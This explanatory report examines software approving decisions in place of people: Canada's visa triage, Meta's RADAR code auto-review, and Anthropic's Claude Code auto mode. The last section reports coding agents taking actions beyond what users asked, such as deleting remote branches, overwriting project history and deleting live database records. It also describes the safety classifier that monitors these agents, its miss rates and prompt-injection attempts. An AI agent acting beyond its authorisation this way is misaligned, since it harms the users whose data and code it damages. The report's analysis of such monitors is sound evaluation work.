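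Across the whole caseload, the pilot saved much less than 87% of officers' time, because only 40% of applications were in Tier 1. It saved at most 35%, assuming the other applications took at least as long as low-risk files and the pilot did not speed them up. IRCC (2022) reported that by January 2022 the system had helped process more than a million applications from high-volume countries. If it saved six minutes per application on 40% of a million applications, it saved about 40,000 hours in total, which is the work of roughly six full-time officers over nearly four years. The actual saving could be quite different, since India's share of routine files may not match China's.

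As in the invented permit office at the start, applicants would notice this saving of work only if it shortened the queue. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* credits tools of this kind with reducing processing times, and IRCC's 2022 briefing for the parliamentary committee says that the system helps shorten them and that some applicants got decisions sooner. Neither source gives figures for the reduction, so the claim that total processing times fell rests on the department's own statements. Even a before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, because the pandemic closed offices and disrupted travel two years after the pilot began.

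### Waits in the system for spouses

In April 2021, IRCC introduced a similar tool for people in Canada whose spouse or partner sponsors them for permanent residence. It also approves eligibility in straightforward cases, while officers assess the other cases and make all final decisions. The Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) provides independent evidence on waits for these applicants. The audit did not cover visitor visas, for which such evidence is missing.

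Applications whose eligibility was approved automatically took 7.7 months on average, compared with 9.5 months for those that officers assessed manually. The tool selects simpler cases, which might have finished sooner even without it, so the 1.8-month difference does not show how much time the tool saved.

IRCC had planned for officers to spend the time saved on manual cases, so that all applicants would wait less. The auditors found that IRCC never checked whether overall processing times had fallen. It knew that officers were finishing the automatic cases first to meet annual admission targets, leaving the manual ones behind, and had no plan to narrow the gap. During 2022, the average age of backlogged applications in this programme rose from 27 months to 47. The tool was not the only cause, since IRCC processed newer applications ahead of older ones in all eight programmes in the audit.

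The admission targets also limit how much automation can help. If officers complete a fixed number of applications each year, faster eligibility decisions change who gets an answer first but not how many people get one. CT scanner capacity may have limited the gains in LungIMPACT in the same way. Visitor visas have no annual target, so saving officers' time is more likely to shorten that queue.

Waiting times varied by country. The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to manual processing, and those applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. Applicants from India and South Korea received automatic approvals more often and waited less than average. The auditors acknowledged that conditions in some countries make cases more complex, but IRCC had not examined how much of the difference this explained.

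IRCC accepted the recommendation to examine and reduce such gaps. It promised to monitor waits for both groups and to move staff after further analysis, but said that equal times were neither expected nor possible because manual cases need more work. In an assessment of a related work permit tool, IRCC says that it controls how to share any efficiency gains and that it expects times to fall for all groups. Times can fall for all groups only if IRCC moves staff. In December 2023, an auditor told a parliamentary committee that it had not yet done so (openparliament.ca, 2023).

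### Checks on the automatic approvals

Canada's National Research Council reviewed the visitor visa system in 2018 and called the methodology "excellent". Nalbandian objects that the council is a government body, so the government was effectively assessing itself. A more basic limit is that the council reviewed the method before the system had handled any live applications. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) also notes that the review does not cover everything in the later federal directive on automated decisions.

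The impact assessment rates the system's potential impact as moderate. It relies on safeguards such as a review for discriminatory effects and officers' power to overturn an approval. These precautions are reasonable, but they don't show how often the approvals are correct.

A daily blind check provides better evidence. IRCC gives 10% of Tier 1 files to officers for full review without telling them that the software has approved eligibility. Nalbandian reports that the officers and the software agreed on 99% of these files from the launch until February 2020.

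The software approves every Tier 1 file, so the agreement rate is the share that officers would have approved too. Officers would have refused about 1% of the files it approved. For 400,000 Tier 1 files, that would be 4,000 wrong approvals. If officers would have refused 20% of a million applications, or 200,000, the software would have approved 2% of those. The audit sample is large enough to estimate a rate of about 1% precisely, unlike the samples of low-risk mammograms, where cancers are extremely rare.

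Officers can also be wrong, and two officers reviewing the same files would probably disagree about some of them. If they disagree on more than 1%, the software's result is as good as anyone could expect. IRCC also tracks visitors who break the rules after arriving, which is closer to the outcome that matters. However, the 99% figure is old and does not cover the newer models. In January 2022, IRCC updated the China and India models and added a third for all other countries, whose applications may be harder to judge. It says it still checks that results match those of full human review.

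### Why the software may only approve

The argument for letting software approve applications but not refuse them is that a wrongful refusal does more harm than a delay. If the software fails to recognise a good application, an officer reads it and the applicant loses some time. If the software could refuse, the same mistake might stop someone from visiting a dying relative, and they would have to reapply or go to court. According to Laferrière and McPherson, one of the department's principles is to start with "the least impactful intervention".

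A wrong approval still does harm if the visitor overstays, but the applicant has no reason to report it and the officer who makes the final decision is unlikely to notice it. Nalbandian argues that telling officers not to revisit eligibility encourages complacency. In reply, the department points out that officers can overturn the software's approval, but an officer who spends 52 seconds on a file has little opportunity to find a reason to do so. Having officers reread every file would catch more mistakes but remove most of the time saving. The quality of automatic approvals therefore depends much more on the rules and the blind checks than on the officer's final decision.

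Approve-only automation may also change how officers treat the applications that the software doesn't approve. Suppose that 80 of every 100 applications deserve approval and the software correctly approves 40. Officers then review the other 60, of which 20 don't deserve approval. They used to refuse one applicant in five and would now refuse one in three, even if they judged each file as before. Seeing a higher share of weak applications might make them more suspicious of borderline ones.

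Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a legal blog, raises the possibility that knowing which tier the software assigned to a file may also implicitly sway the officer. In San Francisco, radiologists recalled a larger share of flagged women when they knew that AI had flagged them, though the reason is uncertain. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), which prepares the minister for questions in parliament, officers are trained that the lack of an automatic approval does not mean they should refuse. As a further safeguard for visitor records, IRCC (2022) sorts non-routine cases using only rules developed with officers, so machine learning does not determine how complex they appear.

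Rules learned from past decisions can also repeat past bias, as the migration researcher Petra Molnar objects in a Daily Hive article. IRCC responds that the tools never refuse anyone and that it reviews the rules for discriminatory effects. Under an approve-only system, biased rules would first lead to longer waits for some nationalities, as may have happened to the Haitian applicants. They would affect refusals only if the sorting also influenced officers.

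### Secret rules and the courts

IRCC keeps the rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their answers to them. This is a sensible defence against fraud, but applicants whose files are classed as non-routine cannot find out why. IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* (2020) identified nine privacy risks in the China pilot, including whether applicants received proper notice, and reported that IRCC had resolved them or planned to. Researchers also struggle to get information. Nalbandian contacted 198 people at IRCC and the refugee board, and 89% did not agree to an interview, many for fear of revealing something confidential.

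According to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, applicants say they can't tell whether a person made the decision, and no independent review has examined whether the newer AI sorting produces uneven outcomes. The department publishes more impact assessments than any other federal body, but these describe what each system does in general, not what happened to a particular file.

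The courts have so far offered limited help with this. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man challenged the refusal of his work permit, arguing in part that software had made the decision. The Federal Court found that an officer had made it, and held that the decision had to be judged on whether it was reasonable, regardless of whether AI had contributed. The case concerned Chinook, a tool that displays applicants' information in a convenient form and, according to IRCC, contains no AI. The case did not test the rules for visitor visas. Refused visitors would find those rules hard to challenge anyway, because an officer makes every refusal.

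### How far the system extends in 2026

The department's automated tools have now assessed more than 7 million applications. The three visitor visa models cover every application from outside Canada. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists similar tools for other programmes:

| Application | What software may approve |
|---|---|
| Visitor visas and visitor records | Eligibility |
| Spouses and partners, in Canada and overseas | Eligibility of both sponsor and applicant |
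| Work permit extensions, post-graduation permits and International Experience Canada | Eligibility |
| Privately sponsored refugees | The sponsor's part only |
| Electronic travel authorisations and emergency travel from Ukraine | The whole application, in some cases |

The department also published an impact assessment for a tool that handles study permit extensions in November 2025, according to the Open Government Portal.

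The last row of the table is the exception to the rule that an officer always decides. Software approves eligibility and admissibility and makes the final decision for some applicants under the temporary Ukraine measure and for some electronic travel authorisations, which are a lighter check for travellers who don't need a visa. These systems use only rules that officers wrote. Unlike the woman from Shanghai, people whose applications the software approves don't have to wait for an officer.

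IRCC does not allow generative AI, such as ChatGPT, to support decisions on applications. Since 2023, it has used machine learning to look for patterns of fraud and identify applications that may need further verification. The officers who decide those applications do not see the tool's output directly, so that they don't refuse someone merely because software flagged their application.

### What the law requires of the human reviewer

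Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, grades federal systems from level 1 to level 4 by their potential impact. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a level 1 system in another department permit decisions "without direct human involvement". The directive applies the same rule to level 2 but requires a person to make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, places the visitor visa system at level 2.

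The directive therefore does not require an officer to make the final decision on a visitor visa. Canada's immigration act also lets officers use an electronic system to make decisions. The department could probably automate more of these approvals, as it already does with travel authorisations. It would still have to assess the system's impact, check its quality, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

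The European Union's AI Act treats software that helps authorities examine visa applications as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to review every case in full. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says who the overseer should be or how to enforce the duty. Most companies have until December 2027 to comply, postponed from August 2026. The deadline for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2028.

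Colorado's new rules go furthest in defining a real review. The state's attorney general adopted them in November 2026 under a law on automated decisions that takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the text as it applies to hiring. If software ranks, scores or classifies a candidate and the employer sees the result before or while deciding, the software is presumed to have materially influenced the decision. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that the person deciding independently analysed substantial other information and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so. Evidence that the employer has decided against the software's output also helps. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut the presumption.

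If Canada had such a rule for visas, an officer who saw a file's tier before refusing it would need evidence of a full review. The reflexive approvals that Hsu and colleagues warned about in banks would not meet that requirement.

When the Colorado rules cover a hiring tool, a rejected candidate can ask for a human review. The employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without using AI in the review. The rules are not yet final, and a court has suspended enforcement of the law until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. If the rules take effect as written, an employer could still reject candidates within minutes, but a candidate who contests the decision might wait more than six weeks for a person to reconsider it.

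## Code changes at Meta: low-risk changes accepted without a human reviewer

At Meta, software can approve a low-risk code change and put it into use without anyone reading it, whereas in Canada an officer still finishes a routine visa application after software approves one stage. Meta reports that these code changes finish sooner and cause far fewer problems than other changes. But the software picks the safest changes, which would probably have done well anyway.

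### Why code review became a bottleneck

At large software companies, a colleague usually reviews a programmer's proposed change before it is added to the company's shared code. The colleague reads the change, asks for corrections and eventually accepts it. Review catches some mistakes, makes code easier to read and keeps colleagues informed about code they didn't write. As further safeguards, Meta runs automated tests, releases changes in stages and monitors its live services, so that engineers can quickly undo (revert) a faulty change.

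AI now writes code much faster than people can read it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the increase. The changes that people submitted were also about twice as long, in lines of code, as a year earlier. If the AI agents' changes grew at the same rate, the number of lines to review per developer roughly tripled. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, although the paper doesn't give the size of the drop. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

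### One change through RADAR

Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review; a "diff" is Meta's word for a change), which is a form of delegation. Changes that pass every check go into use without human review, and the rest go to a person.

When RACER, Meta's AI tool for routine coding tasks, submits a change such as deleting unused code, RADAR first checks the record of the runbook RACER followed. Runbooks are prewritten instructions, one for each type of task. Over the past 60 days, the runbook's changes must have caused no production incidents (failures in live services), and reviewers must have rejected few of them and engineers reverted few. The runbook also needs enough accepted changes for this record to be meaningful, and it has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks, such as ones that have caused incidents.

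Changes from other sources follow different rules. Some programs make the same edit in thousands of places, such as updating an outdated command. Engineers can approve such a program once, and its changes skip the later AI review. If AI generates the edits, each change must pass the checks separately.

RADAR then applies fixed rules that require a person to review any change to open-source code, code covered by financial reporting law, or code that needs additional reviews.

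The deletion passes, so RADAR checks its risk score. A machine-learning model estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident, and the routing threshold is a percentile of those scores. Runbooks with an established safety record get the 50th percentile, which admits the safest half of changes, and others get the 20th, which admits the safest fifth. Organisations within Meta can choose their own thresholds, and one has set its threshold for automated changes so loosely that it effectively ignores the score and relies on the AI review.

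A percentile threshold sets the share of code changes that qualify but does not cap their risk. If Meta keeps recalculating the percentiles and its code changes become riskier overall, the safest half will become riskier too but will still qualify for RADAR.

Next, a language model reads the code. It looks for safe kinds of edit, such as removing unused code, fixing formatting or adding tests, and for signs of risk, such as a logic error, a security flaw or a large structural change. It accepts the change only if every edit is of a safe kind, it finds no sign of risk, and it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. The confidence requirement gives protection only to the extent that the model is less confident when it is wrong. In Chatrath and colleagues' tests on patient records, some AI systems were much better at this than others. Adams and colleagues do not report how often changes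 rated 8 or above turn out to be faulty.

If the automated tests also pass, RADAR waits for a set delay before putting the change into use. A human reviewer can still reject the change during that time, but nobody has to look at it. RADAR evaluates the finished change, unlike tools that approve an AI agent's individual actions while it works.

### Stricter rules for changes that people write

For changes written by people, the default threshold is the 5th percentile, so only the safest 5% qualify. The author must also have a suitable job or a record of recent changes, and be linked to an on-call team. If the change passes the same kinds of check, the author can put it into use at once and a colleague reviews it afterwards. A change that also passes a second, stricter set of checks can skip that later review. The author can always choose to wait for a colleague's review first.

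The paper doesn't explain why the default is so much stricter for people. One likely reason is that a runbook produces many similar changes with a shared track record, while a developer's next change may be very different from the last one.

In the latest figures, 26% of changes passed the first set of checks. That is hard to reconcile with a 5% limit unless many of Meta's organisations use looser thresholds or the changes that reach these checks are already much safer than average.

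Reviewing a change after it is in use eliminates the wait for review, but a reviewer still has to spend time reading it. This suits code better than most decisions because engineers can usually undo a bad change, though not any harm it did in the meantime.

### What Meta reports

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes RADAR reviewed | 535,290 |
| Changes it put into use | 331,720 |
| Highest daily volume | 25,000 reviewed |
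| Latest approval rate | 60% of eligible changes |
| Reverts | One-third of the rate for other changes |
| Production incidents | One-fiftieth of the rate for other changes |
| Median time from submission to close | "Over 330%" lower than with human review |
| Median time waiting for and undergoing review | 35% lower than with human review |

The approval rate reached 60% after Meta moved the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile. The paper doesn't give the rate before the move, so we can't tell how much difference the threshold made. Adams and colleagues conclude that the looser threshold did not make RADAR less safe. To support this, they would need separate revert and incident rates from before and after the move, but the paper only gives rates for all 535,290 changes together.

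The kinds of change that make up the total are also unclear. RACER put about 3,000 changes a week into use, while RADAR reviewed as many as 25,000 a day, so on busy days most changes must have come from other sources. If many were fixed edits that skipped the AI review, the low incident rate is weak evidence of how well the language model judges code.

### Why the incident rates are not a fair comparison

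RADAR's changes would probably cause few incidents whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes would then cause only 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate would be less than one-thirteenth of the flagged group's, even if people reviewed every change in both groups. Most of RADAR's thresholds are much stricter than the one in this example, and its other rules exclude additional risky changes.

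Meta could report this ratio even if RADAR had increased incidents. Suppose low-risk changes cause one incident per 100,000 when people review them and two when RADAR does, while all other changes cause 100. RADAR's incident rate would be one-fiftieth of the rate for other changes, as Meta reports, even though RADAR had doubled the rate for low-risk changes. If the rate for low-risk changes under human review were four instead of one, RADAR would have halved it, and the ratio would still be one-fiftieth.

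This problem, called selection bias, affects any comparison of AI-decided and human-decided cases in which the AI got the easier ones. It also made it impossible to tell how much time automatic approval saved Canadian spouses. The Swedish mammography trial avoided the problem by assigning women to the two groups at random. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and they describe RADAR's changes as "qualitatively different from the typical human-reviewed diff".

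A footnote in the paper offers a fairer comparison because it considers RADAR and human reviewers on the same changes. Experts examined the incidents caused by RADAR's changes and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. Hindsight usually makes mistakes look easier to spot, so the experts were, if anything, likely to overestimate what a reviewer would have caught. However, the paper doesn't report how many incidents there were, how the experts made their judgments or whether they were independent of the RADAR team. The comparison also leaves out cases where a reviewer would have prevented a smaller fault that nobody recorded as an incident.

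A smaller problem is that the rates may be too low, because Adams and colleagues calculated them as a share of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not put into use. If those changes never went into use, the rates per change in use would be about 1.6 times higher. The incident rate would then be about one-thirtieth of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate a little over half.

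### What "over 330%" could mean

A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure most likely means that changes with human review took over 330% longer than RADAR's, or more than 4.3 times as long. That would be a reduction of at least 77%. If human review instead took 3.3 times as long, the reduction would be 70%.

The paper's closest measure of how long a decision takes is the time from submission to close. The 35% figure covers only the part of that time a change spends waiting for and undergoing review. Both measure elapsed time, not a reviewer's reading time.

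Together, the two figures suggest that faster review explains only a small part of the gain. Suppose a change with human review takes 100 hours to close and one handled by RADAR takes 23. RADAR's review stage can't be longer than 23 hours. If it is 35% shorter than the human review stage, the human stage lasts at most 36 hours, and faster review accounts for at most 13 of the 77 hours saved. This calculation is rough because medians can't be combined exactly this way.

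Some of the other 64 hours may come from RADAR putting changes into use automatically, whereas a developer might leave an accepted change until the next morning. Some may also come from RADAR's changes being simple and rarely needing corrections, which is not an effect of RADAR itself.

Adams and colleagues say they used a difference-in-differences method, which compares how two groups change over time and so removes any constant difference between them. But they don't publish the model, and they describe the results as observational estimates. The 35% reduction is therefore plausible, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

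The paper also doesn't report what happened to the changes that still needed a human reviewer. Meta built RADAR because the review queue was growing, but the paper doesn't state whether the share reviewed within 24 hours has recovered. Low-risk changes are probably quick to read, so accepting them automatically may have saved reviewers little time.

### How Meta could find out

A randomised trial would settle most of these questions. After RADAR approved a change, Meta could randomly either put it into use automatically or have a human review it first. Both groups would contain the same kinds of change, so any difference in incidents, reverts or time to close would be due to the human review.

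The trial would have to be large because incidents are rare. Suppose one approved change in 10,000 causes an incident. If RADAR is as safe as human reviewers, Meta would need about 330,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate with 95% confidence. RADAR could approve that many in about six weeks at its busiest pace, but people would have to do 330,000 reviews that Meta built RADAR to avoid. Reverts are probably more common than incidents, so a smaller trial could compare those.

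This design would not show whether RADAR shortens the queue for everyone else, because changes in both groups would compete for the same reviewers. To measure that, Meta would have to introduce RADAR to some teams before others, in random order.

Meta could also compare incidents and times for changes just above and below the risk threshold, without running a trial. With a threshold at the 50th percentile, a change at the 49th is almost as risky as one at the 51st, but only the first can skip human review, so the comparison would remove most of the selection bias. Meta should already have the records. An audit sample, like Canada's blind check of routine visa files, would also help.

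### Slower reviews at hundreds of firms

Other companies have the same bottleneck. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, estimates that successive generations of AI tools raised coding activity by 180% but software releases by only 30%. It attributes the gap to human bottlenecks, of which review is only one.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from an analytics platform to compare firms before and after they adopted AI coding agents. The comparison made use of the fact that firms adopted them at different times. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, agents raised the number of proposed changes by 23%. The number of completed tasks did not clearly increase, and the study could rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led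 to revisions.

A November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers. In the blog post *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) gives the study's main estimates for firms that adopted agents.

| Measure | Change after adopting AI agents |
|---|---|
| Proposed changes | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
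| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

A 60% longer wait with 36% more changes is in line with queueing theory if reviewers were already busy. The 13.7% increase in completed tasks is less certain. It is above the plausible range in the August version, so the estimate seems to depend a lot on which firms and months the study includes.

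"Active review" is probably elapsed time too, including any time the author spends on corrections. If it meant reading time, 36% more changes, each taking 58.5% longer, would have more than doubled total review labour. Woodruff reports an estimated increase of only 43.4%, while coding labour fell by 22.7%.

About 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing, so changes had to wait for them. A survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), found no link between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume. The most overloaded developers may be the keenest to try the tools, which could hide any benefit.

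Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly either, because people already familiar with the code did 83% of the reviews. Woodruff argues that the slower reviews are an effective safeguard, since bug reports did not rise even though developers submitted much more code. He adds that firms paying for an analytics platform may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor substitute for data on outages.

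Firms have a strong incentive to speed up review. Woodruff describes a simulation by Chen and Stratton in which software output rises by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Woodruff worries that managers will speed up review by letting software approve more changes, which would make approval times look just as good as faster human review would.

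### One firm that bypassed the queue

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in ten months. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

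| Share of changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes tripled, so these shares imply about 1.7 times as many reviews with comments as before. Reviewers were therefore not doing less work, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

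The time within which 90% of accepted changes at Meta finished rose to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell in early 2026. For changes that got a human review with comments, it rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because fewer changes went through this slower queue, which made the bottleneck seem to disappear. These times start when the author begins saving work on the change, so they include some coding as well as the wait for a decision.

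He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But the study had no data on outages, and these measures would not show slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

This company seems to have reacted differently from the typical firm in Chen and Stratton's study, where reviewers wrote more comments on each change. Its public target may partly explain this, because counting accepted changes encourages quick approval. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the depth of review as well as output, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*,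 OpenAI and StrongDM have already gone well beyond skipping review for low-risk changes, building systems in which AI agents develop software with little or no human involvement.

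## Permission prompts in Claude Code: a classifier in place of human approval

Before a code change is ready for review, the AI agent writing it may have stopped dozens of times to ask the developer for permission. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits files and runs commands on the developer's own computer. A bad command could delete a database or publish a company's private code, so Claude Code originally asked before every file edit and command.

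At each permission prompt, Claude Code waits for a decision. In August 2026, Anthropic began handing most of these decisions to a second AI model by default, in what it calls auto mode. This is delegation, like RADAR at Meta. Anthropic has fairly strong evidence that auto mode stops more dangerous commands than people who click through prompts do, but much weaker evidence that work finishes sooner.

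### What the stops cost

Answering a prompt takes only seconds. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. One group had to approve every action and spent an average of 142 seconds on the prompts. In another, a model allowed eight of the actions and passed the other ten to the person, and the average was 120 seconds. The model reduced the number of prompts by 44% but the time spent on them by only 16%, probably because it handled the ones that people could approve at a glance. The time saving may be due to chance, since the groups were small and people's times varied a lot.

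Those seconds are only review time, and the agent also has to wait for the person to notice the prompt. If a coding task needs 40 approvals at eight seconds each, review takes a little over five minutes. If the developer goes into an hour-long meeting just before the tenth prompt, the task finishes an hour later, although the review time is the same. Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says the main drawback of the prompts was that a developer could not start a large task and walk away.

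*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) quotes an October 2026 Anthropic study which found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Permission prompts probably cause only part of this. Anthropic's staff already had auto mode by default in August, so if the figure describes their sessions after that, most of the waiting must have been for something else, such as new instructions or someone to read the results.

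### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. According to *permission modes*, Anthropic's current documentation for the product, the developer's rules apply first and can allow or forbid particular commands. Auto mode ignores rules so broad that they would let almost any program run. Reading files and editing files inside the project normally need no check. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including most commands and internet connections, and each check adds a short delay.

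Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a developer who types "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of the same code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server and prepares to delete some of them. The classifier blocks the deletion because it is irreversible and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

The classifier receives the developer's messages and the action the agent is about to take, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page don't reach it.

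When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the developer gets prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the developer approves the action. After most false alarms, therefore, the agent retries instead of waiting for a person.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it at greater length and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of actions.

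| Test set | Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from staff sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage made interruptions about 20 times rarer but let through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic could have chosen to miss fewer dangerous actions by interrupting more often. The 17% miss rate is the most realistic because those actions came from real sessions, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

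In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, it sometimes treated a developer's request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

These error rates don't show whether the classifier is better or worse than the people it replaces, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful.

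The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures are enough to calculate how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they stopped just six of the 116 that it missed. If their misses were independent of the classifier's, they would have been expected to stop about 16, so the commands that the classifier missed may also have been harder for people.

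Anthropic was testing its own product, and chose both the commands and the people. The testers had no project of their own to protect. A developer whose company's database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt and is more likely to understand it. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. Developers at work probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match the classifier.

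The experiment also didn't count false alarms, so software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's 0.4% false-alarm rate suggests that it rarely blocks actions it should allow, but that rate was measured on an earlier version and a different set of actions.

### Why people approve almost everything

People who answer many similar requests tend to stop looking closely at what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic found signs of it among the testers, who stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. It's unclear whether the dangerous prompt was timed at random, so testers with long sessions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

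Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, though. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had stayed as alert as they were at the start, the overall share of dangerous commands they didn't approve would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%.

Another likely reason is that prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, found that uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of them. A prompt might show the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever is in the script. In Yan's experiment, where prompts described each action in plain language, people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those that went beyond the task. That is far more than 13.6%, but the comparison is loose because the actions and the people were very different.

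Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in that experiment. In the group with the model, seven of the ten actions the model referred to people went beyond the task, and people approved 46% of those. A third group set rules in advance, mostly choosing to have the assistant ask first. They saw 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only about 40% of the actions they should have stopped. Having a classifier send doubtful cases to people therefore doesn't ensure that people decide them well.

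In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because nearly all the actions are safe. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they do object to some things. But rejecting a plan often just means asking for changes, which a plan is more likely to need than a single command.

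A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off, and 49.5% of people using the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. In 80 of the 290 incident reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some of these users had accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session.

Some tools learn from past approvals which actions to stop asking about. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference. A developer who has clicked "yes" 30 times may be tired or in a hurry.

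### Harm and output in everyday use

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from customers who allow it to use their data. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

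These percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged one in 100 manual sessions but three in 100 auto mode sessions, perhaps because agents do more in a session when nobody stops them. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate overall despite its lower rate among flagged sessions. Anthropic has not published what share of each kind of session it flagged. Developers also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

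Auto mode users on the Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes, which is the main figure for speed. This measures throughput, so it doesn't show how much sooner individual tasks finished. The developers who adopt auto mode may also be the ones who already used agents most. If auto mode does cause the increase, some of the gain may be lost to longer waits for review. Chen and Stratton found that firms using coding agents submitted more changes and then waited longer for someone to review them.

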